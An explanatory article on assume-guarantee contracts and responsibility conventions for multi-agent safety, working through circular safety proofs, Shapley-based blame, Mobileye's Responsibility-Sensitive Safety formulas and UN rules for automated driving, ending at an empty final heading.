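# Assume-guarantee contracts and responsibility conventions for multi-agent safety

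## Safety guarantees that depend on what others do

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a machine is safe. When the machine shares its surroundings with other drivers, robots or programs, the proof usually depends on an assumption about how they behave. An assume-guarantee contract makes this dependence explicit by stating a component's guarantees together with the assumptions they require about everything around it. Computer scientists developed the idea in the early 1980s for networks of computer processes, and researchers now also apply it to self-driving cars, robots and learning programs.

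A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot prevent a collision if they close in. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and the surrounded car has no such action. Driving on any highway with more than two lanes leads to this position, so requiring a car to avoid it is impractical. Their own rules, written for the company Mobileye, therefore aim only to ensure that the car never causes a crash, though others may still crash into it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, concludes from the same example that nobody can ensure a vehicle's future safety without suitable assumptions about the other vehicles.

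### Agents, traces and contracts

An agent is anything that chooses actions in a shared environment, such as a driver, a pilot, a robot or a program. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) write a policy as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

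A trace is the sequence of states in one run, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in theory without end. The same policies can produce many different traces because chance and the environment also affect each run. A proof of safety has to cover all of them.

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, treat a requirement as a set of traces, namely those that satisfy it. Two kinds matter here:

- A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any breach shows up after finitely many steps. If two robots collide at step 40, the first 40 steps settle the matter and nothing later can repair it.
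- A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. However long the robot has waited, the good thing may still come, so a finite record need not reveal a breach.

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. An agent meets the contract if every trace it can produce that satisfies A also satisfies G.

*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) works through an emergency-braking system built from such contracts. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and sends speed commands. It assumes, among other things, that the obstacle starts between 20 and 30 metres away, and it guarantees a stop command when the distance falls to 10 metres. The vehicle assumes that the commands stay within a permitted range, and it guarantees that its speed at the next step will be within half a metre per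 second of the command. The supervisor therefore guarantees part of what the vehicle assumes.

The general formula for combining two contracts takes account of this. It starts by adding to each guarantee all the traces on which that agent's assumption fails, which changes nothing about who meets the contract. Writing ¬X for all traces outside X, the combined contract is then:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

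When two agents' contracts are combined, the combined guarantee requires the pair to keep both agents' guarantees. The combined assumption starts with both agents' assumptions and adds every trace that the two guarantees already exclude. This weakens the assumption, so the outside world need not supply what one agent already supplies to the other. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) takes this framework from Benveniste and colleagues (2018). According to *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026), the combined contract is the strongest one that holds for any system whose parts meet their own contracts.

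### Two robots at a doorway

Matters get harder when two agents rely on each other. Suppose two robots wait on opposite sides of a doorway. Both run the same program: start outside, and at each step copy what the other robot did one step earlier. Now give them these contracts:

- Robot 1 never enters the doorway, assuming robot 2 never does.
- Robot 2 never enters the doorway, assuming robot 1 never does.

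Each robot's guarantee is the other robot's assumption. The unconditional conclusion that neither robot ever enters is correct here, but deriving it by cancelling the two assumptions is circular.

The circular argument fails, however, if the contracts say "eventually enters" instead of "never enters". Each robot still meets its contract, because it copies the other and so enters one step after the other does. But both start outside, so neither ever enters. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates this with two small programs, each of which keeps copying the other's variable. Both variables start at 0, and the circular argument is valid for proving that they always stay at 0 but not that they eventually become 1.

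The combination formula alone does not distinguish the two cases. Let M₁ be the set of traces on which robot 1 keeps its promise, and M₂ the same for robot 2. For these two contracts, the formula gives the assumption M₁ ∪ M₂ and the guarantee that either both robots keep their promises or neither does. So if at least one robot keeps its promise, both do. A trace on which both break their promises still satisfies the guarantee, because each contract requires its robot to keep its promise only if the other robot does.

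Abadi and Lamport rule out that trace with a stronger contract that refers to time. If the assumption has held through step t, the guarantee must hold through step t+1. A short induction then proves the "never enters" promises.

1. At step 0 both robots are outside the doorway.
2. Suppose both have stayed out through step t. Robot 2 has then kept its promise through step t, so robot 1 must keep its own through step t+1. The same holds with the robots swapped.
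3. Both therefore stay out through step t+1, and so on for every later step.

If either robot broke its promise, there would be a first breach, and the robot that committed it would have no excuse, since the other had kept its promise at every earlier step. This argument depends on the one-step delay. If the robots could react to each other within a single step, both could enter at step 5, each because the other did.

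The induction does not work for promises that something will eventually happen. A robot that never goes through the doorway breaks its promise at no particular step, so there is no first breach to rule out. Abadi and Lamport call these failures "sins of omission".

The first theorem strong enough to handle circular safety promises has been traced to Misra and Chandy (1981), *Proofs of Networks of Processes*. Their method covers processes that communicate only by messages and specifies each process by a pair of assertions. A follow-up by Misra, Chandy and Smith (1982), *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples*, proves safety by induction on the number of messages sent, and proves liveness with a technique similar to proving that a program terminates.

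Abadi and Lamport's more general 1993 result mainly requires the assumptions to be safety properties, but the guarantees may include liveness. So a robot that assumes the other will keep out of the doorway can promise to get through it eventually. Circular liveness promises need additional proof techniques. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) recounts that Stark gave a rule for noncircular liveness promises and McMillan later gave one for circular ones.

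All this makes safety the easier property to prove, but a proof of safety doesn't show that a system does anything useful. As Abadi and Lamport observe, a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property, so two robots that never move count as safe.

### When the assumption fails

Suppose a car's contract guarantees that it will not hit the car in front, assuming that the car in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared. The car in front then hits a fallen tree and stops so abruptly that the assumption is false on this trace. The implication from A to G now holds vacuously, meaning that it is true whatever the following car does. The contract therefore requires nothing of the following car, which would meet it either by braking as hard as possible or by accelerating into the wreck.

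The version with time steps is slightly stricter because it binds the following car up to and including the step at which the assumption first fails. Neither version distinguishes a slight breach from a gross one, so the guarantee is void whether the car in front brakes at 8.1 or hits a tree.

Writing an assumption down does not make it true. In Abadi and Lamport's keyboard example, the designer assumes that the user never presses two keys at once. The system can't prevent the user from doing so, so the designer can guarantee only that it behaves properly if the user presses one key at a time.

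Two agents with the same guarantee can offer very different protection if their assumptions differ. A contract is stronger when it assumes less (A contains more traces) or guarantees more (G contains fewer). If a car is guaranteed to be safe only when every other vehicle stands still, its contract is easy to prove but useless on a road. The proof also doesn't show how often the other agents satisfy the assumption, which somebody has to settle by observation, regulation or agreement. The contract (A, G) guarantees nothing when the assumption fails, so some designers add a weaker fallback guarantee for that case.

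### Three senses of responsibility

After a collision people ask who was responsible, and researchers on multi-agent systems use that word in at least three ways.

- Breach of a rule: an agent is responsible if it broke a rule that the others were relying on, which is how Hasuo would assign liability for a crash.
- Ability to prevent: an agent is responsible if the harm occurred and it had a strategy that would have prevented it, the test that Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, apply to groups of agents.
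- Share of the effort: an agent is responsible to the extent that it gives up what it wanted to do in order to keep everyone safe, the quantity that Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, estimate from driving data.

These can point to different agents. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) imagine two autonomous vehicles approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow. Braking would stop the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. Neither brakes, and they crash.

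Mu and Najib define responsibility as the ability to prevent a crash, and divide it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each participant makes. The first vehicle gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first had the better chance of stopping. The shares total 0.88 because the vehicles would still have crashed with probability 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6) if both had braked, and neither is responsible for that part. If a rule required the second vehicle to give way, and blame depended on who broke the rule, the blame would shift to the second vehicle regardless of how well it could brake.

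The test of ability can also leave nobody responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) describes decision procedures that can produce outcomes no single agent had a strategy to prevent.

### Conventions, drift and agents that learn together

Many assumptions about other agents come from convention. A convention is a regularity of behaviour that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) contrasts driving on the right in the United States, which is a convention, with eating and sleeping, which are regularities but not conventions. Head-on collisions would be avoided just as well if everyone drove on the left, but each American driver keeps right because the others do.

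The philosopher David Lewis gave a precise account of convention in 1969. His conditions, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include that nearly everyone conforms, that they believe the others conform, and that this belief gives them a reason to conform. The two robots at the doorway are similar, since each keeps out as long as the other does. But the robots' promises are secured by an induction, while a convention depends on beliefs, which can change. A driver who starts to expect others on the left no longer has that reason to keep right.

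Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour, through learning or adaptation, that breaks others' assumptions about it. *GenAI-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Distributed Agent Intelligence* (2025) uses "policy drift" more loosely, for policy updates that change the conditions other agents face. The narrower meaning is more useful for contracts, because an agent can change a lot and still do everything that others rely on.

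Co-learning agents update their policies at the same time, and for them change is the normal condition. From agent i's point of view, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after its own action aᵢ is

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, π₋ᵢ for their joint policy, and the sum runs over everything they might do. P describes the physical world and may never change. Pᵢ changes whenever the others learn. If robot 2 enters the doorway on 10% of occasions early in training and on 60% later, then robot 1's risk of meeting it there rises from 10% to 60%, in the same doorway and with the same policy.

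When other agents are also learning, each agent's environment changes as their behavior changes. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it undermines both predictions and the standard proofs that a single learning agent will settle on a good policy. Those proofs assume a fixed environment, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that they no longer apply once other agents learn too.

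The induction for the two robots is less fragile than this suggests, because it does not depend on their particular policies. Robot 2 can relearn its behaviour completely and robot 1's guarantee still holds, provided that robot 2 stays out of the doorway at every step, including while it is learning. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it adjusts an agent towards higher reward, and the agent may learn to enter the doorway if doing so increases its reward. Robot 1's contract then requires nothing further of robot 1, and since robot 1 is also learning, its policy may drift next.

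## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules that define how much room a self-driving car must leave around itself and what it must do when it has too little. A car that follows the rules may assume that other road users stay within stated limits on braking, acceleration and speed, and it stays within the same limits itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues published the rules in 2017 for Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and revised them heavily in 2018.

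The alternative to rules is to drive test cars until their record looks good enough, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first argue that this would take too much driving. Human driving causes about one death per million hours. They suppose that the public will accept self-driving cars only at one death per billion hours, and confirming that rate takes about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, translate this into 1,000 employees driving day and night for 114 years. A clean record can also be luck, since a car that crashes once in N hours on average has at least a 13% chance of completing N hours without a crash. Every software change restarts the count, because other drivers may react to the changed car in ways they never reacted to the old one. A simulator doesn't solve this unless its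 simulated drivers react correctly to manoeuvres that nobody has tried before.

The 2017 text formalises four common-sense rules, and later versions have five:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. When moving into another car's path, leave it room to react.
3. Treat right of way as "given, not taken".
4. Drive with extra care wherever something may be hidden from view.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

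### The safe following distance

Rule 1 becomes a minimum gap, large enough for the rear car to stop in time even if the front car brakes as hard as the rules permit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate it as

d = max(0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂))

where

- v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ the speed of the front car;
- ρ is the response time, the longest that the rear car may take before it starts to brake;
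- a is the hardest that the rear car may accelerate during the response time;
- b₁ is the weakest braking that the rear car may use after the response time;
- b₂ is the hardest braking that the front car may use, which must be greater than b₁.

The terms v₁ρ and ½aρ² add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The next term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

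The proof considers the worst behaviour that the rules permit.

1. The front car brakes at b₂ immediately. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes only at b₁.
2. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is the slower one from then on, because it brakes harder. The gap then shrinks until both have stopped.
3. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.
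4. At the start it is positive. At the end it equals the starting gap, plus the front car's stopping distance, minus the rear car's. That is positive exactly when the starting gap exceeds the part of the formula after the zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for the rear car's braking and 8 m/s² for the front car's. During the response time, the rear car travels 6.1 metres and accelerates to 20.6 m/s. It then needs 53.0 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The safe distance is 6.1 + 53.0 − 25 = 34.1 metres.

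Cars moving towards each other need a different safe distance. If a stationary car suddenly reverses towards a parking space and the car behind hits it, few people would blame the car behind. The safe distance in such cases is the room both cars need to stop, and the car moving against the direction of the lane has to brake harder.

### Dangerous situations and blame

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also defines a safe lateral distance. The distance is safe if a small margin μ would remain between the cars after both accelerated sideways towards each other for the response time and then slowed until they stopped moving sideways. Cars always wander a little within their lanes, so the rules ignore sideways movement smaller than a set amount.

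Four definitions turn these distances into a test of responsibility:

- A situation is dangerous for two cars when both the lengthwise and the lateral distance are unsafe.
- The blame time is the last safe moment before the situation became dangerous. The 2018 text replaces this term with "danger threshold".
- The proper response is the manoeuvre that each car must carry out from the blame time onwards.
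- A car is responsible for a crash if it departed from its proper response at any time between the blame time and the crash. Both cars can be responsible.

The proper response depends on which distance was still safe at the blame time. If it was the lengthwise distance, as for two cars in one lane, the rear car must brake at b₁ or harder after the response time, and the front car must not brake harder than b₂. If it was the lateral distance, as for two cars side by side, each car must stop moving towards the other.

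This settles who is responsible for a reckless cut-in, where a driver swerves into the next lane just ahead of another car and is hit from behind. The lateral distance was safe until the swerve, so both cars had to stop moving sideways. The car that stayed in its lane was already complying. The car that cut in did not comply, so it is responsible even though the other car ran into it.

A car in a line of traffic is the rear car to one neighbour and the front car to another. With the values above, it satisfies both duties if it makes an emergency stop at any rate between 4 and 8 m/s². Because such duties never conflict, a car can check each neighbour separately and obey all the resulting limits at once.

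Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove their main theorem, that a car is never responsible for a crash if it reacts within the response time, keeps to the limits on speed and acceleration, and makes the proper response in every dangerous situation. The proof is by induction, much like the one for the two robots at the doorway. The car starts in a safe situation or at a standstill. At each later step, either the situation is still safe or the car has been responding properly since the blame time. The car never has to predict the distant future, which would be hopeless with so many other drivers.

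The theorem covers only planning mistakes and assumes that the car knows the positions and speeds of other road users. The 2017 paper addresses sensing errors with a separate statistical argument, based on combining several sensing systems and checking them on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

### A crash that leaves the proof intact

If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. The rear car needs 59.1 metres to stop in the worst case but has only 54.1, so it hits the stationary car at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

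The proof still holds, because it covers only front cars that brake at 8 or less. Under RSS the front car is responsible, since it braked harder than its limit in a dangerous situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe such limits as upper bounds on reasonable behaviour. The limit of 8 is not a physical one, and in another example they suppose that a car can brake at 10.

Under a literal reading of the definition, even a front car that stopped abruptly because it hit a fallen tree would be to blame. Hasuo excludes such cases. In his example, a comet strikes the front car, and he treats this as an act of God for which the rear car is not responsible either.

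Under RSS, the rear car still has duties after the front car has broken the assumption, whereas the plain contract of the previous section would require nothing more of it. The 2017 text includes a "minimal evasive effort", under which a driver must brake for a car that has cut in improperly, even though the other driver is at fault. Rule 5 generalises this into a duty to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. If the rear car in the earlier example can brake at 8 m/s² without another car hitting it from behind, it should, and it then stops with more than 21 metres to spare. In an example from Mobileye, an object suddenly appears in the car's path, and the car must veer into the next lane if that avoids the crash without causing another, even where crossing the line would normally break a traffic rule.

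This duty is a weak fallback guarantee because it requires the car only to try, and no theorem shows that trying will be enough.

### Junctions and hidden road users

At a junction the rules give one route priority. A situation is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route, so the car on the main road need not slow down for every vehicle that approaches from the side. A green light also gives priority, but priority is "given, not taken", meaning that it doesn't entitle a driver to hit somebody. If a car has run a red light and is stuck in the junction, a driver with a green light and enough room must brake, and shares responsibility for the crash if they don't.

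The same reasoning applies to pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light. An approaching car may assume that she will stay on the pavement and may keep its normal speed. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must stop. If she steps out too late for the car to stop, it is not responsible for hitting her.

The car also needs assumptions about road users it cannot see. A car leaving a car park beside a building cannot rule out that somebody is approaching very fast, and it could never pull out if it had to allow for any speed. The 2017 text therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed, for example 60 km/h on a street with a limit of 30. The car creeps forward slowly enough to be safe from anyone driving at up to 60 km/h, and a driver who was going faster is solely responsible for a resulting collision.

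Children behind parked cars are the hardest case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car ready for the worst would have to drive below 1 m/s, slower than walking pace, even 5 metres away from the parked cars. They reject this as too defensive. The 2017 text instead clears the car of responsibility on two conditions: it braked properly from the moment the child became visible, and between then and the collision its average speed was lower than the child's. For a hidden spot x metres to the side, this permits a steady speed of

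v = b₁(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/b₁)).

With the braking and response time used above, a car with 5 metres of clearance may travel at about 5.2 m/s, or 19 km/h. A collision is still possible at that speed. The authors argue that it would either be slow or involve a child moving much faster than the car, and that common sense would then blame the child. This is a judgment about acceptable risk, and the formulas only implement it. The 2018 text instead lets the car assume a limit on how fast hidden pedestrians move sideways into its path.

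### The "utopia" claim

Leaving hidden road users aside, every crash has at least one responsible party, so if no road user were ever responsible for a crash, there would be no crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia". The reasoning is circular, since each car relies on the others, but it is valid because every crash can be traced to somebody's departure from the proper response.

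Hidden road users complicate the claim. A car following another at 30 m/s on a motorway may find a third car standing still in the lane when the car ahead swerves at the last moment. To be safe against this, the follower would always have to leave about 45 metres, assuming that it brakes at 10 m/s², and motorway drivers often leave much less. RSS therefore lets the follower assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is wrong, the follower may hit the stationary car without being responsible. The car that swerved behaved improperly but was not in the collision, so the 2018 text accepts that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party.

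The same text proves that crashes of this kind also disappear if everyone complies. The proof is by induction on the distance between two road users.

1. Two road users 10 centimetres apart must be able to see each other.
2. Suppose that all pairs closer than some distance behave as though they can see each other, and take a pair at that distance who cannot. A third road user must be standing between them.
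3. That road user is closer to each of them and responds properly to both. Neither of the hidden two can then dismiss the other's presence as unreasonable, so each must allow for it.

As written, the proof assumes that the obstruction is another road user. If a building or fence blocks the view, safety depends on everyone keeping to the assumed speeds.

The result does not depend on how any car's software works, so the cars can keep learning as long as they always stay within the limits. But every human driver, cyclist and pedestrian must stay within them too. Hasuo calls it unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate accidents, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may not follow the rules. On mixed roads, only the weaker theorem applies, that a compliant car is never responsible for an accident, and this gives no estimate of how often other people will crash into it.

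### Common sense or law

The meaning of "responsible" changed between the two versions. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that RSS was meant to capture blame as people ordinarily judge it, not as the law assigns it. People may fault a driver for failing to brake even when the other driver broke the law.

The 2018 text presents RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. That duty requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, but it doesn't define what is reasonable. The text adds that an interpretation can be valid but useless. For example, if "careful" meant never making anyone else adjust, a car could change lanes only into a gap that already fits it, and it would block traffic and confuse the people around it.

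Manufacturers do not know where their liability for a self-driving car ends. Hasuo suggests that RSS could mark the boundary, because a vehicle that respects its principles would not be responsible for an accident. Courts are not bound to agree, however. Other schemes judge fault by whether a careful driver could have prevented the crash, and under them a car that had followed every RSS rule could still be at fault.

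### RSS as a contract and as a set of obligations

Hasuo's main contribution is to separate what RSS assumes from what it guarantees. He treats each rule as a pair. One part is a condition that the car can check at once, such as the safe distance, and the other is a proper response. The pair must meet two requirements:

- If the condition holds and the car then carries out the proper response, no collision follows, provided that the other vehicles respect the five principles.
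- While it carries out the response, the car respects the five principles itself.

The safety requirement assumes that others follow the principles, and the responsibility requirement guarantees to others that the car follows them too. Hasuo rigorously proves safety for one car following another, but he acknowledges that his argument for responsibility is informal because the principles are ordinary sentences with no exact definition. Each of the many types of driving situation also needs its own rule and proof.

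In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) state the principles more exactly in deontic logic, a logic of what agents ought to do. They formalise rules 1 to 3 and leave out rules 4 and 5, which they consider too vague. They also draw from the 2018 text a permission to drive assertively, so a driver who wants to change lanes does not have to wait forever for a perfect gap.

Rule 3 forbids drivers to take the right of way but doesn't require anyone to give it, so everyone could obey it by waiting at the junction forever. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas fix this by adding an obligation on the group as a whole to let somebody go. Another problem is that one obvious way of writing the ban on taking the right of way would absurdly give a car sliding on a wet road, unable to stop, a duty to make everyone else give way.

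Their most serious finding concerns checking neighbours one at a time. RSS makes a car answerable for collisions between itself and another car, but not for collisions between two other cars. A driver who brakes repeatedly may cause the car behind to do the same, until a third car runs into the second. In the logic, if a car is not required to refrain from helping to cause such a crash, it is permitted to help cause it. This step treats whatever RSS leaves unregulated as permitted. In the braking example, RSS would still hold the third driver responsible for following too closely, but the driver who set off the chain would escape blame.

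Roohi and colleagues found a different omission when they wrote out the 2017 rules for cars on a straight road. The original response time covers only how long a car takes to react. The rules assume that speed and distance are measured exactly and instantly, but real sensors lag. Suppose that the front car in the worked example has been braking at 8 m/s² for a tenth of a second and has slowed to 19.2 m/s. The safe distance is now 36.1 metres, but a rear car using data a tenth of a second old still calculates 34.1. If the cars are 35 metres apart, the rear car classes a dangerous situation as safe.

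With such delays, two cars in the same crash can have different blame times, so each might have responded properly from its own blame time onwards. Roohi and colleagues left open whether every crash still has a responsible party, and the utopia claim depends on the answer. They also found that nine verification tools could not express their problems.

They also objected that, under the 2017 wording, a rear car that had stopped in a dangerous situation could never move again. The later text changes that wording, and Mobileye now describes the car as braking until it restores a safe distance or stops, whichever happens first.

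### Who sets the numbers

RSS's requirements depend on its parameters, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set. They allow different values for human and robotic drivers, and for dry, wet and icy roads. The table shows the worked example recalculated with one value changed at a time. The figures in the last column are for cars that are all 5 metres long and keep exactly the minimum distance.

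| Change to the example at 20 m/s | Safe distance | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 m | 1.7 s | 1,840 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 39.1 m | 2.0 s | 1,630 |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m | 2.8 s | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 16.5 m | 0.8 s | 3,360 |

More cautious assumptions about other drivers require larger gaps, so fewer cars fit on the road and others are more likely to cut in. The 2017 paper argues that, with reasonable values for these assumptions, normal driving stays well within the rules, but it offers little evidence. It invites readers to try some values and presents a demonstration of a car getting through a difficult merge.

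The parameters also determine who is at fault. With the front car's braking limit at 8 m/s², the front car was responsible for the crash in the example. If the limit is 10 m/s², the same braking is permitted, and a rear car following at only 34.1 metres was already too close. The rear car is then responsible if it had not begun its proper response. A manufacturer that chooses its own parameters therefore has some control over when other people are to blame.

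IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, addresses part of this. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model for automated vehicles has to make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake or accelerate, and matches them to common traffic situations. It doesn't specify values for these assumptions or require RSS, although Hasuo cites the work on the standard as a notable case of people advocating RSS. According to Mobileye, a 2019 Chinese industry standard does use RSS as the basis for defining minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and the proper response.

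*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) makes the best-known criticism of the parameters. Braking depends on tyres, slopes and road surfaces, which can change during a stop. If the rear car in the example reaches an icy patch where it can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car is still on dry road, the safe distance grows from 34 metres to 87. A car that always allowed for such a change would be useless in traffic, but without that allowance its safety guarantee fails on ice.

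They also extended the formula to cover collisions that happen while both cars are still braking. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear car, but a robotic car with good brakes may brake harder than the car in front. For example, if a rear car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and a front car at 20 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², the original formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres, ignoring response time. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds are equal, so it crashes from a gap of 7 metres, even though the stopping distances alone suggest it would stop behind the front car.

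Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, so the proposed fix came partly from inside the company. The three authors suggest dividing driving conditions into many small domains, each with its own parameters. Safety within a domain is then proved where possible, and the uncertainty lies in whether the car has correctly recognised its domain. Others have tried to make the rules less restrictive. Hasuo cites an extension that lets the car swerve as well as brake, which shortens the distance it has to keep.

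### RSS in use

Mobileye still presents the five rules as the way its self-driving cars should keep their distance, yield and deal with blocked views. Hasuo describes an arrangement in which a complex, unverified driving program normally controls the car while a simple monitor checks the RSS conditions. When the conditions are about to be violated, the monitor hands control to a second program that carries out the proper response, then hands it back once the distance is safe again. Only the monitor and the second program need a proof.

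In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) of Ulm University adapt RSS to cars that plan their paths on a remote server, which saves computing power on board but adds a delay. They ran 500 simulations each for local and remote planning. In 99% of runs, the response time was at most 0.319 seconds with local planning and 0.450 seconds with remote planning.

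An extension of RSS for cars that use remote planning adds a state called "guarded" between "safe" and "dangerous". In this state, the distance is too short for remote planning but still long enough for the car to switch back to local planning and respond. With the speeds and braking limits in the worked example, a car using remote planning would be safe above 38.8 metres, guarded between 36.4 and 38.8 metres, and in danger below 36.4 metres. In the guarded state, the car starts its own planner at a low rate, which cut the average switching time from 96 to 54 milliseconds.

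In simulation, cars with the extended rules spent less time in dangerous situations while using the remote planner than cars with two earlier systems, but they also used the remote planner less. Danger was measured by RSS, so the comparison shows that the cars followed the rules better, not that they would crash less. The group also made eight test drives on public roads, during which a second vehicle deliberately provoked dangerous situations. Seven times the car entered the guarded state and returned to safety without switching. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous with its own planner already prepared, and four times it went directly from safe to dangerous.

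Setting the response time ρ to a value that covers 99% of cases weakens the guarantee, because the RSS theorem requires the car always to react within ρ. Dehler and colleagues calculate that a system running ten times a second would exceed ρ about once every ten seconds. They consider this acceptable because the next cycle follows a tenth of a second later and will very probably be on time.

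## Judging fault by whether a careful driver could have prevented the crash

Under RSS, an agent is at fault if it departed from a prescribed manoeuvre. The main alternative is a counterfactual test, which replays the crash with one agent's behaviour changed and everything else kept the same. If the replay ends without a crash, that agent could have prevented it. Courts have long used a version of this test when they ask whether harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct.

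Whether an agent is at fault under this test depends on which driver we imagine in its place. A driver with instant reactions and perfect foresight could prevent nearly any crash, so this standard would put almost everyone at fault. Vehicle regulators instead use a competent and careful human driver as the standard.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed. It took effect on 22 January 2021, according to its Spanish text, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 157 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, according to the copy at MarkLines. An amendment recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

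The regulation's treatment of cut-ins is close to an assume-guarantee contract. The system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in, provided that three conditions hold. Lexploria reproduces the first two: the other car keeps a steady speed, lower than the automated car's, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The third concerns the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap divided by the closing speed v. When the other car's tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, the TTC in seconds must satisfy

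TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35.

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs a gap of v²/12 to lose a closing speed of v. Dividing that gap by v gives the first term, v/12. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

For situations outside these conditions, a fallback guarantee requires the system to reduce the danger no less than a skilled and attentive human driver would. The automated car therefore still has a duty when another vehicle cuts in too sharply for the formula to apply.

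Besides the careful-driver standard, Regulation 157 sets a minimum following distance, which is 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. The RSS formula gives 25.0 metres with the example values from the previous section.

An appendix to the regulation gives guidance on which crashes a careful driver could prevent. Its original model driver notices a cut-in once the other car has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and is braking at about 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. If this driver would also have crashed, the guidance classes the crash as unpreventable.

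### The 2026 rules for automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations consist of two texts because countries share vehicle rules under two agreements, from 1958 and 1998.

Under the 1998 agreement, each country starts its own process for adopting the rules into national law and can decline to adopt them if it explains why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Draft Regulation 185, the text under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

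A central principle of the new rules for automated driving systems is that a system must perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). But according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring on the road.

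GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes proposed guidance that treats the careful driver as a "technology-neutral comparator". Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, taking national differences into account. They could simulate a reference driver, judge the system's behaviour directly, or combine several methods, with no method presumed better. Two manufacturers could then defend different reference drivers, and one might count a crash as a failure while the other judges it unpreventable. RSS has the same problem when manufacturers choose its parameters.

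### Generating crashes and replaying them

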